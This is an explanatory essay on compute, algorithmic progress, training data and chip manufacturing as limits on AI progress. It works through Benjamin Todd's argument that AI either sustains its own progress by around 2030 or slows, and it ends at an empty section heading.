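# Compute, algorithms and researchers as limits on AI progress if AGI does not come soon

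## Why AI progress depends on inputs that must keep growing

Artificial intelligence (AI) has improved quickly since about 2010, when deep learning, the training of large artificial neural networks on data, began to take over the field. Each year, developers have used several times more computing power to train their best systems, and the money and research staff behind those systems have also grown much faster than the world economy. Some forecasters argue that growth at this pace cannot last much beyond the end of the decade. They think AI progress will slow unless AI can sustain it by then. Benjamin Todd makes this case in *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, which the careers non-profit 80,000 Hours published in March 2025 and revised in October 2026.

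Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means AI that does almost all cognitive work at least as well as people do, but definitions differ. Todd defines it as AI that is better than humans at almost all cognitive tasks. *AI in 2030*, a 2025 report from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in the field, defines it as AI that can match a skilled human on any cognitive task. A single lasting weakness would therefore be enough to rule out AGI under Epoch AI's definition, but not under Todd's.

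AI in late 2026 meets neither definition, though in some fields it has advanced faster than forecast. In August 2025 Todd predicted that AI would solve 32% of FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved nearly all of Tier 4, an even harder set of problems. Yet on software tasks, the best models reach an 80% success rate only on work that would take a human expert two or three hours at most.

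### The scaling law

Developers train a large language model in two stages. In the first, pretraining, the model learns to predict text. At each point in an enormous body of text, it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Software then adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, so that the token that actually came next gets a slightly higher probability. The model's error on this task, the pretraining loss, is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave the correct token. A model that always gives the correct token a probability of 1/2 has a loss of 0.69, and one that always gives it 1/4 has a loss of 1.39. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), argues that most other techniques in modern AI only harness the intelligence that comes from learning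 to predict.

In the second stage, reinforcement learning (RL), the model attempts tasks and the software rewards success. For example, the model might write out its reasoning for a mathematics problem with a checkable answer. If the answer is right, the software adjusts the parameters to make similar reasoning more likely.

Pretraining and RL both consist of arithmetic operations, each called a FLOP. A model's training compute is the total number of FLOP used across both stages. The highest estimate so far is about 9.4 × 10^26 FLOP, for GPT-6 Astra, according to Our World in Data, a statistics website that draws here on Epoch AI's database.

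Jared Kaplan and colleagues found in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) that loss falls along a regular curve as models, datasets and compute budgets grow. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, gives the basic form:

L(C) = L∞ + A · C^(−α)

Here L is the loss, C is the training compute, and L∞ is a floor on the loss that more compute cannot lower. A and α are positive constants that researchers fit to data. For language models α is small. If it is 0.05, ten times more compute multiplies the excess loss (the part above the floor) by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89, which removes 11% of it. Each further tenfold increase removes 11% of what is left, so the first three remove about 11%, 10% and 9% of the original excess. Halving the excess takes roughly a million times the compute.

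So each time compute is multiplied by the same factor, models improve by roughly the same amount, at least over a few such multiplications. The law is a pattern in data, and its slope varies between experimental settings; *From Approximation to Emergence* warns against reading it as a universal theorem. Even so, Kaplan (2026), now chief science officer at Anthropic, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that the law is dependable enough for developers to use loss to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining.

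The abilities that people use follow a similar but rougher pattern. Epoch AI found that each tenfold increase in training compute had recently added about 14 points on GPQA, a test of doctoral-level science questions, and 19 on a set of hard competition mathematics problems. Compute explains a little under half of the variation in GPQA scores between models of different designs. Epoch AI's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance* shows that overall scores follow an S-curve as models grow, rising slowly at the bottom and top and quickly in the middle, and that single tasks are harder to predict than the average. A similar relation holds when a finished model runs for longer. When OpenAI let its reasoning model o1 think for up to a hundred times longer than normal, accuracy on coding problems rose by equal amounts each time the thinking time was multiplied by the same factor.

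Steady progress therefore needs exponential growth. Training compute for notable models has grown about 4.3-fold a year since 2010, by Our World in Data's count, which is equivalent to tenfold growth every 19 months. Adding a constant amount each year would not keep up that pace. A company that trains on 100,000 chips and buys another 100,000 every year doubles its compute in the first year, but increases it by only 50% in the second year and 10% in the tenth.

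RL loosened this constraint for a while. In 2024 it took up a tiny fraction of training compute, so developers could increase it much faster than the total. GPT-4 had barely beaten guessing on GPQA, but o1, which OpenAI made by applying RL to an existing base model, scored 70%. RL now accounts for most training compute, as Todd notes, so it can grow only about as fast as the total. The rapid scale-up of RL was therefore a one-off gain, meaning growth that comes from using a larger share of something finite and ends when that share cannot rise further.

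OpenAI's pretraining figures fit this account. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 came out almost three years apart but differed little in pretraining loss, so nearly all the company's progress in between came from later stages of training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) reports that the loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. The exact ratio is somewhat uncertain because the test data is a small sample of OpenAI's own code. The acceleration is compatible with the scaling law, which relates loss to compute rather than to time. Larger training runs or better methods could produce it.

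### Effective compute

Better methods reduce the training compute needed to reach a fixed level of capability, and the yearly reduction is called algorithmic progress. If last year's model took 3 × 10^25 FLOP and an equally capable one takes 10^25 FLOP this year, algorithms have improved threefold. Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models* lists better model architectures and optimisers (the procedures that adjust the parameters) among the causes.

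Better data also drives progress, and may contribute more than better model designs. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, took a public model recipe and a public dataset from each year between 2019 and 2025, trained small models on combinations of the two, and compared their scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Newer data cut the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12, and newer model designs cut it by a factor of 3.7. The relative gains may well differ in large models, which can handle mediocre data more easily.

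Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the efficiency gain from better algorithms. A company with better algorithms can therefore reach the frontier without the largest training run. On the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, and a commenter there relayed company statements that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, some of them at the frontier, took under 10^26 FLOP to train, including RL. The 10^26 figure is roughly a tenth of the estimate for GPT-6 Astra.

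In Todd's round numbers, training compute grows 4x a year and algorithms make each FLOP go 3x further, so effective compute grows 12x a year. Some measurements of the algorithmic gain are higher, such as about 6x from Epoch AI's *Capabilities index*. Since multiplying effective compute by the same factor brings the same amount of progress, a year's progress depends on the logarithm of Todd's 12x. That is 1.08 tenfold steps, with 0.60 from compute and 0.48 from algorithms. The table shows what happens when either growth rate falls.

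| Growth in training compute per year | Algorithmic progress per year | Growth in effective compute per year | Size of the yearly step | Time to gain 12x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4x | 3x | 12x | 100% | 12 months |
| 2x | 3x | 6x | 72% | 17 months |
| 4x | 1.5x | 6x | 72% | 17 months |
| 2x | 1.5x | 3x | 44% | 27 months |
| none | 3x | 3x | 44% | 27 months |

If compute growth fell from fourfold to twofold a year, the yearly gain in effective compute would shrink by a little over a quarter on a log scale. If training runs stopped growing altogether, algorithms improving at their old pace would still deliver 44% of the original gain. The differences become large over several years. Todd estimates that effective compute rose about 300,000-fold between GPT-2, which could just about stay on topic for a couple of paragraphs, and GPT-4. A gain of that size takes five years at 12x a year, but eleven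 and a half at 3x, the rate from algorithms alone.

The table treats the two growth rates as independent, which probably makes the bottom row too optimistic. Researchers find better algorithms by running experiments, which use compute. Many improvements also help only in large training runs. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates this with invented numbers for "mixture of experts", a design in which only part of the network works on each token. In the example, the design cuts the compute needed by a factor of 1.1 in a run of 10^20 FLOP and by a factor of 4 in a run of 10^25 FLOP. If training runs stop growing, the gains from scale-dependent improvements stop growing too.

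### The slowdown argument

With these pieces in place, Todd's argument comes down to three premises and a conclusion.

1. AI keeps improving at a steady pace only while effective compute keeps multiplying, and that takes exponential growth in both computing power and research effort.
2. These inputs draw on finite supplies of chip-making capacity, electricity, money and capable researchers.
3. At current rates, growth in the inputs will start to run into those limits at some point between about 2028 and 2032.
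4. So either AI is sustaining its own progress by then, or progress slows.

The scaling law supports the first premise's claim about computing power. The premise's claim about research effort rests instead on the observation that each discovery tends to make the next one harder to find, so maintaining a constant rate of discovery takes a growing number of researchers.

After 2032, developers' compute would still grow and algorithms would still improve, but by a smaller factor each year. Todd expects progress to slow gradually, and thinks two years' worth might take five to seven years if growth in compute and in the workforce both fall sharply.

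This differs from the familiar claim that scaling has "hit a wall", which sometimes means that the scaling laws have broken down, or that loss keeps falling while useful abilities no longer improve. Epoch AI found little public evidence for either. For example, GPT-4.5 was among the first models known to exceed GPT-4 in training compute, and its benchmark scores were roughly on trend. Epoch AI did find a compelling case that each further increase is harder to obtain, because of the money, power, chips and data it takes. Todd's argument needs only this last claim. He and Epoch AI differ slightly on timing. Epoch AI saw no single compelling reason for the trends to break before 2030, which is compatible with them breaking soon afterwards.

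The premises also do not establish when AGI will arrive. It is unclear how much more scaling AGI would take, or whether it needs an algorithmic advance nobody has made yet, and Epoch AI concludes that trends in compute cannot show when it will arrive. Todd summarizes the outlook as either reaching AGI by around 2030 or seeing progress slow significantly, but he calls this a simplification. AGI could also arrive in the 2030s, while progress is slower. If the premises hold and AI has not begun to sustain its own progress, AGI becomes less likely to arrive in any given year once the inputs stop growing so fast.

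Under this argument, AI progress could overcome these limits in two ways. AI products might earn enough to pay for each larger round of chips, power stations and training runs, which would give suppliers reason to expand. Or AI might do enough of the research that a shortage of human researchers no longer holds back the search for better algorithms. Either could begin with systems that fall short of AGI.

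## What has made computing power for AI grow so fast

The training compute of frontier language models has grown about 5x a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). This is slightly faster than the 4.3x a year for notable models of all kinds since 2010. Developers increased compute by buying more and better chips, giving each training run a larger share of the available chips, and letting it run for longer. They can keep buying chips as long as someone pays and factories can supply them, but the share used for one run cannot exceed 100% and in practice will stop well short of that.

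Four quantities multiply to give the compute in a training run:

training compute = spending on chips × computing power per dollar × share of the chips used in the run × length of the run

Leaked data reported by Transformer, a news site that covers AI, suggests that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips for 90 to 100 days. The run took roughly 2 × 10^25 FLOP, so each chip averaged about 10^14 useful operations a second. GPT-6 Astra took about 47 times as much compute. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described it as the company's first run on more than 100,000 chips, according to PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest*. Using four times as many chips explains only part of the increase, and the remaining factor of about 12 came from faster chips and probably a longer run.

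The quantities multiply together, so their growth rates do too. The table gives a rough breakdown for the industry, where the share is the fraction of all the world's AI chips.

| Source of growth | Growth per year | Can it continue? |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on AI chips | 1.7x to 2x | While buyers can pay and suppliers can expand |
| Computing power per dollar | 1.5x to 1.6x | Yes, though perhaps more slowly |
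| Length of the run | 1.4x | No, one-off gain |
| Share of the world's chips in one run | about 1.2x | No, one-off gain |

The 1.2x is inferred from the other growth rates. If the compute stock (the computing power of all AI chips in use) grows 3x a year and training runs lengthen by 1.4x a year, another factor of 1.2x is needed to reach fivefold growth. Some of that may come from using chips more efficiently. In a sample of 22 models, Epoch AI found that the fraction of a chip's peak speed that developers use rose by about 1.1x a year, which would account for half of the 1.2x.

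Without the one-off gains, training compute would grow only as fast as the compute stock, at 2.5x to 3x a year. Those gains therefore account for between a third and two fifths of the growth since 2020, measured on a log scale.

### Chip sales and the compute stock

In an article for 80,000 Hours, Todd estimates that spending on AI chips doubles each year and that the chips become 1.6x more efficient at AI work. Together these increase the stock of computing power 3.2x a year, which Todd rounds to 3x. The 1.6x is an extrapolation from spending and training compute, but Epoch AI measured something similar directly. It found that since 2023, a dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49% more computing power each year, after inflation. Performance per dollar barely changed until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

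Part of the efficiency gain is also one-off. Chip designers have sped up AI work by storing numbers in fewer bits, since arithmetic on shorter numbers needs less circuitry. Todd, citing Epoch AI, reports that specialised circuits for 16-bit numbers are about 10 times faster than ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, and those for 8-bit numbers about 12 times faster. From 8 bits, designers can halve the length only three more times before they reach a single bit.

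Epoch AI reported in autumn 2026 that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5x a year since 2024. It grew roughly sixfold in 2023, when the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4 set off a rush for Nvidia's new H100 chip. Dividing 2.5 by the 1.49x improvement in performance per dollar gives spending growth of about 1.7x a year, somewhat below Todd's 2x. Sales growth may have slowed further after 2024, but Epoch AI did not find the slowdown statistically significant. Nvidia was also between chip generations and had not booked any sales of its next chip, Rubin, by July 2026.

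One supplier's sales can jump in a single quarter. Broadcom, which makes Google's TPU chips, shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026. According to Josh You's *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents*, those chips had as much computing power as 2 million H100s, twice the previous quarter's total. For comparison, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put all AI chips sold up to about the start of 2026 at just over 15 million H100-equivalents.

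Growth in the stock of compute follows growth in sales with a delay. Suppose the stock is 100 units and companies buy 200 more in a year, which triples it. If purchases then grow 2.5x a year, companies buy 500 units in the second year and 1,250 in the third. The stock grows 2.7x and then 2.6x, and its growth rate gradually approaches 2.5x. If purchases instead stayed at 500 units a year after the second year, the stock would still grow by about 60% in the third year, but by less every year after that. The world's stock seems to be following a pattern like the first case. Epoch AI estimates that it tripled in 2025, and Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, estimates that total compute capacity grew 2.6x over the latest year.

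Growth of 2.5x a year is slower than the recent rate for the industry but close to Nvidia's longer-run rate. The stock of computing power from all major chip designers grew about 3.3x a year from 2022, according to Epoch AI, while the stock from Nvidia alone had grown 2.3x a year since 2019. The surge after ChatGPT may therefore have been the exception.

Raw arithmetic speed also understates what the newer chips can do. Li found that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6x in a year, because memory and the links between chips improved as well. Some of this gain should help training, since much of the compute in reinforcement learning is used to generate the model's attempts.

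### The share that goes to one run

According to Todd, training compute grew 4x a year while the stock of computing power grew 3x, because each run took a rising share, which grew by a third each year. The share is of a whole year's computing, so it rises if a run uses more chips at once or lasts longer. Lengthening runs by 1.4x a year would be enough on its own to produce that growth in the share.

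How much further the share of computing used for final training runs can rise depends on where it started. Epoch AI estimated that about $500 million, or 10%, of the roughly $5 billion OpenAI spent on research computing in 2024 went on the final training runs of released models. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data and other research. A share that starts at *s* and grows by a factor *g* each year reaches a ceiling *F* after ln(*F*/*s*) / ln(*g*) years. Half is a generous ceiling, because companies also need computing to work out what to train. At Todd's 1.33x a year, the share goes from 10% to 50% in 5.6 years, which is early 2030. If training compute instead grows fivefold a year while the total stock grows threefold, the share grows 1.67x a year and reaches half in 3.1 years, during 2027.

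A company can also acquire a larger share of the world's chips. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that a frontier training run occupied about 2.5% of installed capacity. A company that owned a fifth of the world's AI chips and put half of them into one run would reach 10%. If the share used by one run grew 1.2x a year, it would take 7.6 years to rise from 2.5% to 10%.

The leading developers have been gaining a larger share of the world's AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about 4x a year in 2024 and 2025, faster than the world's stock. Anthropic spent $433 million on computing in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Josh You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. This is another one-off gain, because once a few developers hold most of the world's AI chips, their computing power can grow only as fast as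 total production.

AI companies use the same chips to train models and to serve customers. Transformer cites an estimate that 44% of OpenAI's compute goes to inference, which means running finished models for users. Sevilla found in *Is a compute crunch coming?* that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them. A company that gave half its chips to a training run would have to turn paying users away.

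It is unclear whether training runs have been using a growing share of the world's chips at any one time. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* gives yearly growth of 2.4x for the computing power used in frontier training, barely above the 2.3x for the stock of Nvidia chips. But a regression in the same analysis implies growth of about 3.2x, with a range of 2.3x to 4.3x. These figures are hard to reconcile, and they are compatible with anything from a flat share to one growing by 1.4x a year or more.

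### How long a run can usefully last

There is firmer evidence that frontier training runs have become longer, by about 1.4x a year since 2020. Epoch AI attributes roughly a third of the growth in training compute to longer runs, though on a log scale a 1.4x increase accounts for closer to a fifth of fivefold annual growth.

A developer that starts a run commits, more or less, to the chips and methods available that day. A rival that waits can start with better ones and may finish with a stronger model. To see the trade-off, suppose a model must be ready by a fixed date, and that starting a year later multiplies the effective compute gained per day of training by *G*. A run of *T* years then delivers effective compute proportional to

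T × G^(−T)

which is greatest when *T* = 1/ln(*G*). If chips improve 1.49x a year and algorithms 3x, *G* is about 4.5 and the best length is eight months. Including the growth in spending, at 1.7x, raises *G* to 7.6 and cuts the best length to six months. Epoch AI reaches similar answers: about nine months in one analysis, and six in its most aggressive scenario.

On the current trend, frontier training runs will reach nine months around 2027 and a year around 2029. If developers accept three-year runs, the limit moves to 2031. Once runs stop lengthening, growth in training compute falls from fivefold to about 3.6-fold, unless developers add chips faster. They can do so by spreading a run over several sites, as OpenAI did for GPT-4.5 and Google did for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but that uses up the share of chips sooner.

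If progress slowed, longer training runs would become worthwhile, because developers would gain less by waiting for better chips and algorithms. With chips improving 1.3x a year and algorithms 1.5x, the best length for a run is about 18 months. A general slowdown would therefore allow runs about twice as long, adding one more doubling of training compute. Competition between products favors shorter runs, since few companies want to go 18 months without a new model.

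### Running out of text

Larger pretraining runs also need more data, because compute is roughly proportional to the number of parameters times the number of tokens, and developers normally increase both. Their datasets have recently grown about 2.7x a year, according to Epoch AI. Longterm Wiki cites another Epoch AI estimate that there are around 300 trillion tokens of good text and that developers will exhaust them between 2026 and 2032. At 2.7x a year, a developer that trains on 30 trillion tokens would need all 300 trillion 2.3 years later. It could instead use the extra compute to train a bigger model or to repeat the same text, but each FLOP would then improve the model less.

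Todd replies that models can now produce their own training data, at least where software can check the answers. For example, a developer can have a model attempt 100,000 mathematics problems, keep only the correct solutions, and train the next model on them.

Checking a model's solutions adds information that the model lacked, so training on the correct ones is not circular. If a model solves each problem in a set on 20% of its attempts, ten independent attempts at each problem will produce at least one correct solution to 89% of them (1 − 0.8^10). The next model then learns from these correct solutions, even though its predecessor failed on most attempts. Real problem sets also include some problems so hard that a model may never solve them, however many attempts it makes.

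This reply looks strong for mathematics and programming, but it is weaker for business strategy or good writing, where nobody can check an answer quickly. Todd thinks the method still works there, with AI systems grading the answers, but takes longer and needs more compute. Some gains also carry over to other fields, as when o1 got better at legal reasoning although OpenAI does not seem to have trained it specifically for that. Epoch AI expects synthetic data, together with images and other non-text material, to be enough to keep training runs growing until 2030.

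### Reinforcement learning catches up

Until about September 2024, most language models used around 100 times more compute in pretraining than in post-training, the stages that follow it. Then developers found ways to apply RL to reasoning at scale. Tripling post-training compute became at least as useful as tripling pretraining compute, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), and at first it added almost nothing to the total. The table shows why, for a pretraining run fixed at 100 units of compute.

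| | Pretraining | RL | Total | RL's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | 1 | 101 | 1% |
| After one tenfold increase in RL | 100 | 10 | 110 | 9% |
| After two | 100 | 100 | 200 | 50% |
| After three | 100 | 1,000 | 1,100 | 91% |

The first tenfold increase in post-training compute adds 9% to total training compute. The second nearly doubles the total, and the third multiplies it by 5.5. Epoch AI cites an estimate that post-training compute grows tenfold every four months, at which pace the first two increases take only eight months. In September 2025, Epoch AI predicted that such growth could not last much more than a year. By October 2026, when Todd revised his article, RL already accounted for most training compute and its period of catch-up growth had ended.

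While developers could still improve models cheaply through post-training, they had little reason to build much larger pretraining runs. In an illustrative example from Epoch AI, a model that once needed $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training could reach the same performance with $20 million of pretraining and the same post-training budget. OpenAI was also under pressure to release something soon, and applying the new post-training methods to a very large model would have taken more experiments and time, so it applied them to a smaller one. GPT-5, released in August 2025, probably took less training compute than GPT-4.5, which came out six months earlier.

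Chips were also scarce. Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer that OpenAI had about 500,000 at the start of 2025. To keep up with earlier generations, GPT-5 would have needed a pretraining run of 10^27 FLOP, which would have occupied around half of those chips for three months. Earlier GPT models had each been roughly a hundred times larger than the last. Repeating that increase every two years would require computing capacity to grow tenfold each year, which You considers unrealistic. Repeating it every three years would require nearly fivefold growth each year, which might be feasible.

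So the slower growth of pretraining in 2025 is only weak evidence that bigger runs had stopped working, and events in 2026 suggest that they still worked. Anthropic's Mythos scored well above the trend on a composite of benchmarks. Todd writes that the leading explanation is a significantly larger pretraining run, although most of Anthropic's 2026 models took under 10^26 FLOP in total. OpenAI's pretraining loss began falling much faster early in the year. Epoch AI had predicted that GPT-6 would take more compute than GPT-4.5, and by current estimates it did.

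Training runs are getting larger again, but public estimates do not show a return to fivefold growth for the very largest. The previous record was about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, for xAI's Grok 4 in July 2025, according to Epoch AI. Astra, released 14 months later, used 9.4 × 10^26 FLOP, less than twice as much. OpenAI's training compute grew about 3x a year over the three and a half years between GPT-4 and Astra, roughly in line with the world's stock of chips. These comparisons could mislead because, as Our World in Data points out, about half of the notable models in Epoch AI's database have no compute figure, including many of the newest leading ones.

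You did not expect a pretraining run of 10^27 FLOP before 2027. Todd reports that RL takes up most of the compute used for current models. If that is true of Astra, pretraining took less than half of its compute. OpenAI plans to bring 400,000 chips online for Astra's successors, four times as many as it used for Astra.

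## How many AI chips the world can make

Chip factories cannot meet demand in 2026, and their equipment suppliers need years to expand. Production of AI chips has still grown quickly, partly because factories have shifted capacity to them from chips for phones and computers. Once most of that capacity makes AI chips, production can grow only as fast as the industry adds factories and machines.

### From design to finished chip

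Nvidia designs the most widely used AI chips. Google designs its own with Broadcom, and Amazon and AMD also design their own. These companies outsource manufacturing, mainly to Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC). TSMC makes all of the world's leading AI chips, according to Todd's article for 80,000 Hours.

TSMC makes chips on wafers, thin discs of silicon that each hold dozens of large chips, and builds up the circuits layer by layer. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) cites an OECD finding that chip production can take more than a thousand steps and, for some chips, as many as 500 specialised chemicals. To print a layer's pattern, the factory coats the wafer with a light-sensitive chemical and projects the pattern onto it, a step called lithography. The finest patterns need extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) light,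 and only ASML, a Dutch company, sells machines that can print with it.

Dylan Patel, who runs the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, described these machines in a March 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. A laser hits a droplet of tin three times, twice to spread it into the right shape and once at high power to make it give off EUV light. Mirrors carry the light to a mask, a kind of stencil, and on to the wafer. The mask and the wafer move in opposite directions at about nine times the acceleration of gravity, yet each layer must line up with the one below to within about 3 nanometres. One machine costs $300 million to $400 million.

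The processor also needs memory that can feed it data fast enough. AI chips use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of ordinary memory chips (DRAM) placed right beside the processor. Each of the latest stacks moves about 2.5 terabytes a second, roughly 20 times what ordinary memory could deliver through the same length of chip edge. SK Hynix of South Korea is the main supplier, and Samsung and Micron are catching up. TSMC joins the processors and memory into one unit in the last stage, called advanced packaging.

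The table combines Patel's account and ASML's shipments with figures from Romeo Dean's *Compute Forecast*, published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

| Stage | Main suppliers | Growth in capacity | Time to expand | Main limit in 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Nvidia, Google with Broadcom, Amazon, AMD | Not a matter of capacity | More than a year for a new design | No |
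| Processor wafers | TSMC | About 15% a year | Two to five years for a new factory | Yes |
| EUV machines | ASML | About 45% more machines in 2026 than in 2025 | Years, because of specialised parts and staff | No, but probably from 2028 or 2029 |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | 2.5x in 2024, with 1.6x a year expected after that | About two years for a new factory | Yes |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC | 2.5x in 2024, with 1.6x a year planned through 2026 | Less than for a chip factory | No longer |

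Patel estimates that a chip factory takes two to three years to build, while the *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives three to five. By contrast, Amazon has built data centres in as little as eight months.

According to Patel, the scarcest input in 2026 and 2027 is clean-room space, the part of a factory where the air is pure enough to make chips. Memory makers lost money in 2023 and stopped building factories. They started again only after AI demand pushed up prices, so few new memory factories will open before late 2027 or 2028. Processor wafers are also scarce. When Google asked TSMC for more capacity for 2026, TSMC was sold out and could offer perhaps 5% to 10% extra. Packaging was the main limit a few years earlier, but it is a simpler process and TSMC expanded it faster.

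### Why AI chips could outgrow the chip industry

The semiconductor industry used to grow about 7% a year, according to IO+'s *ASML sees AI influencing every stage*. AI chip production could grow many times faster because it started from a small base. Dean estimated that in 2023 AI chips used at most 3% of the capacity on TSMC's two most advanced families of production lines. Todd puts AI's share of the most advanced capacity at about half in 2026.

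Growth in AI chip output equals growth in total capacity multiplied by growth in AI's share of that capacity. Suppose capacity grows 1.2x a year, and demand is strong enough for AI chip output to grow 1.65x a year until AI chips use all of the capacity.

| Year | Advanced capacity | AI chip output | AI's share | Growth in AI chip output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 100 | 50 | 50% | |
| 2027 | 120 | 83 | 69% | 1.65x |
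| 2028 | 144 | 136 | 95% | 1.65x |
| 2029 | 173 | 173 | 100% | 1.27x |
| 2030 | 207 | 207 | 100% | 1.2x |

Growth in AI chip production looks strong until 2028, then falls within two years to the rate at which the industry adds capacity. AI will not get every wafer, because data centres also need ordinary processors and people will still buy phones. If AI's share of wafers stopped at 80%, growth would fall to 1.4x in 2028 and 1.2x in 2029.

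Demand for AI chips is already crowding out other buyers. Apple used to take most of TSMC's 3-nanometre output, but it is moving to the next generation while Nvidia's newest chips use 3-nanometre. In March 2026 Patel expected smartphone sales to fall from about 1.1 billion a year to 800 million in 2026 and 500 to 600 million in 2027, because memory had become expensive. A gigabyte of HBM takes three to four times as much wafer area as a gigabyte of ordinary memory, so each gigabyte made for AI means three to four fewer for phones and laptops. Consumer devices still account for more than half of memory demand, so memory makers could shift much more of their output to AI.

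Todd gives no source for the estimate that AI already has half of advanced capacity, and its accuracy depends heavily on which factories it covers. It could easily be right for the 3-nanometre lines alone, since SemiAnalysis expects Nvidia to take about 70% of their capacity in 2027. AI's share looks smaller when measured by the use of EUV machines, which can be estimated by working out how many machines a given quantity of AI chips needs.

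The industry counts AI capacity in gigawatts, the electrical power that the chips draw. Patel estimates that a gigawatt of Nvidia's Rubin chips takes 55,000 wafers from the 3-nanometre lines, 6,000 from the older 5-nanometre lines and 170,000 memory wafers. A 3-nanometre wafer goes through an EUV machine about 20 times, which makes 1.1 million exposures. The other wafers bring the total to about 2 million. A machine that exposes 75 wafers an hour and runs 90% of the time completes about

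75 × 0.9 × 8,760 ≈ 590,000 exposures a year,

so a gigawatt of chips a year takes about three and a half machines.

Patel puts AI chip production in 2026 at 20 to 30 gigawatts. That would occupy 70 to 105 of the world's roughly 300 EUV machines, or between a quarter and a third. AI could then at least triple its share of EUV capacity before using all of it. At the growth rates in the table, a share that starts at half reaches 100% in late 2028, while one that starts at a quarter to a third reaches it during 2030. The case for a slowdown in 2028 or 2029 therefore depends heavily on Todd's higher figure, or on some other stage of production running short first.

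### Testing the 20% figure

Todd's low case starts once AI's share can no longer rise. ASML might then be able to supply only enough machines for world chip production to grow 20% a year from 2029. If chips also became 30% better each year, computing power would grow by

1.2 × 1.3 = 1.56x a year.

At that rate it doubles every 19 months, compared with less than eight months at 3x a year. Todd thinks two years of AI progress would then take between three and five years.

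The compute stock would slow down more gradually than chip sales because it follows them with a delay. If the stock has just grown 2.5x in a year and the total computing power of chips sold each year then grows 1.56x annually, the stock grows 1.94x in the first year, 1.75x in the second and still 1.63x in the fourth.

For the 20%, Todd cites remarks by Dylan Patel and says the figure is in line with the AI Futures Project's forecast in *AI 2040*, a scenario in which the United States and China agree to slow AI down. The figure follows from the machine numbers in Patel's interview. Patel counts 250 to 300 EUV machines installed, adds 70 in 2026 and 80 in 2027, and assumes ASML's yearly output reaches a little over 100 by 2030. That makes about 700 machines by the end of the decade. Starting from 275, the midpoint of Patel's range, reaching 700 in five years requires growth of about 20.5% a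 year.

ASML now plans to expand faster than this path. ASML (2026) expects capacity for about 65 standard EUV machines in 2026 and plans to raise it by 30% in 2027, to about 85. It is looking into another 30% increase for 2028, which would bring capacity to about 110. In March, Patel expected ASML to reach that level only around 2030.

Demand has risen further since ASML set out those plans. Xinhua's *ASML explores capacity expansion beyond 30 pct increase for 2028* (2026) reports that ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, expects planned supply to fall short of demand in 2027 and 2028. Fouquet is looking for ways to expand capacity by more than 30% in 2028, and some customers want to place orders for 2029 and even 2030. In September ASML began building a second large campus in Eindhoven.

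If ASML carries out both increases, the world's stock of EUV machines will grow from about 275 at the end of 2025 to 535 at the end of 2028, or 25% a year. If output then stays at 110 machines a year, the stock will grow 21% in 2029 and 17% in 2030, whereas if output keeps rising 30% a year, the stock will grow 27% in both years. On these figures, 20% growth is closer to what happens if ASML stops expanding after 2028, though Todd describes it as what even "a maxed-out ASML" might manage. If the second increase doesn't happen, growth will fall below 20% in 2029.

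Machine counts also leave out speed, which Patel ignored for simplicity. The trade site gentic.news reports that a stronger light source should raise output from about 220 wafers an hour to 330. Both numbers are far above Patel's 75, presumably because they describe new machines under favourable conditions, while factories run a mix of old and new ones. If real output is closer to the rated speed, the world's EUV machines could make more AI chips than Patel's estimate implies.

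High-NA, a newer and more expensive type of EUV machine, prints finer patterns. Intel found that High-NA can replace three exposures with one, according to Wccftech's *The Future Of EUV*. But each generation of chips tends to need more lithography. Patel says lithography's share of the cost of an advanced processor wafer has risen from 17% to 30% since about 2014.

If the number of machines grows 25% a year, the average machine gets 10% faster each year, and chips need no extra exposures, output grows 1.375x a year. If chips also improve 30% a year, computing power grows 1.79x a year, well above the low case but well below the recent 2.5x to 3x. Chips might also improve faster than Todd assumes. Dean uses 35% a year, from Epoch AI's historical trend, and that alone would raise the low case from 1.56x to 1.62x.

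### Long-range forecasts of chip supply

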